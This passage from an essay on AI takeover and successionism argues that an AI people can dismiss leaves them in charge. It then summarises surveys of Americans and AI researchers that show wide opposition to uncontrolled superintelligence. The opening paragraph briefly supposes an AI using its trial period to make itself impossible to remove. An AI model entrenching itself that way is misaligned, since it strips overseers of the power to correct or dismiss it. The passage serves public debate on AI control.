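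A patient can also dismiss her doctor. If people could dismiss the AI, they would still be in charge, and the AI would be more like a very capable civil service. If they could not, a mistake about its values would be permanent. Starting with an AI they could dismiss would let people gain many of the benefits and learn whether it deserved more trust, as long as it did not use the time to make itself impossible to remove.

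### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that many people would oppose an attempt to have superintelligence or digital posthumans take over. Torres goes further, writing that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want this, but that is rhetoric, since nobody has polled them all.

In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues analysed surveys of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 data, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans. 71 per cent also agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, so many respondents evidently thought such beings would matter morally but did not want anyone to create them.

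The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Handing over to machines would violate the requirement of control even if the AI proved safe. Neither survey asked whether people would accept a happy, conscious successor, and results from Americans cannot be generalised to the rest of the world.

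In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers. The median respondent put the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5 per cent. Because the question combined extinction with severe disempowerment, a researcher who expected everyone to die could give the same answer as one who expected people to live on without power. The answers also do not show whether respondents thought either outcome acceptable.
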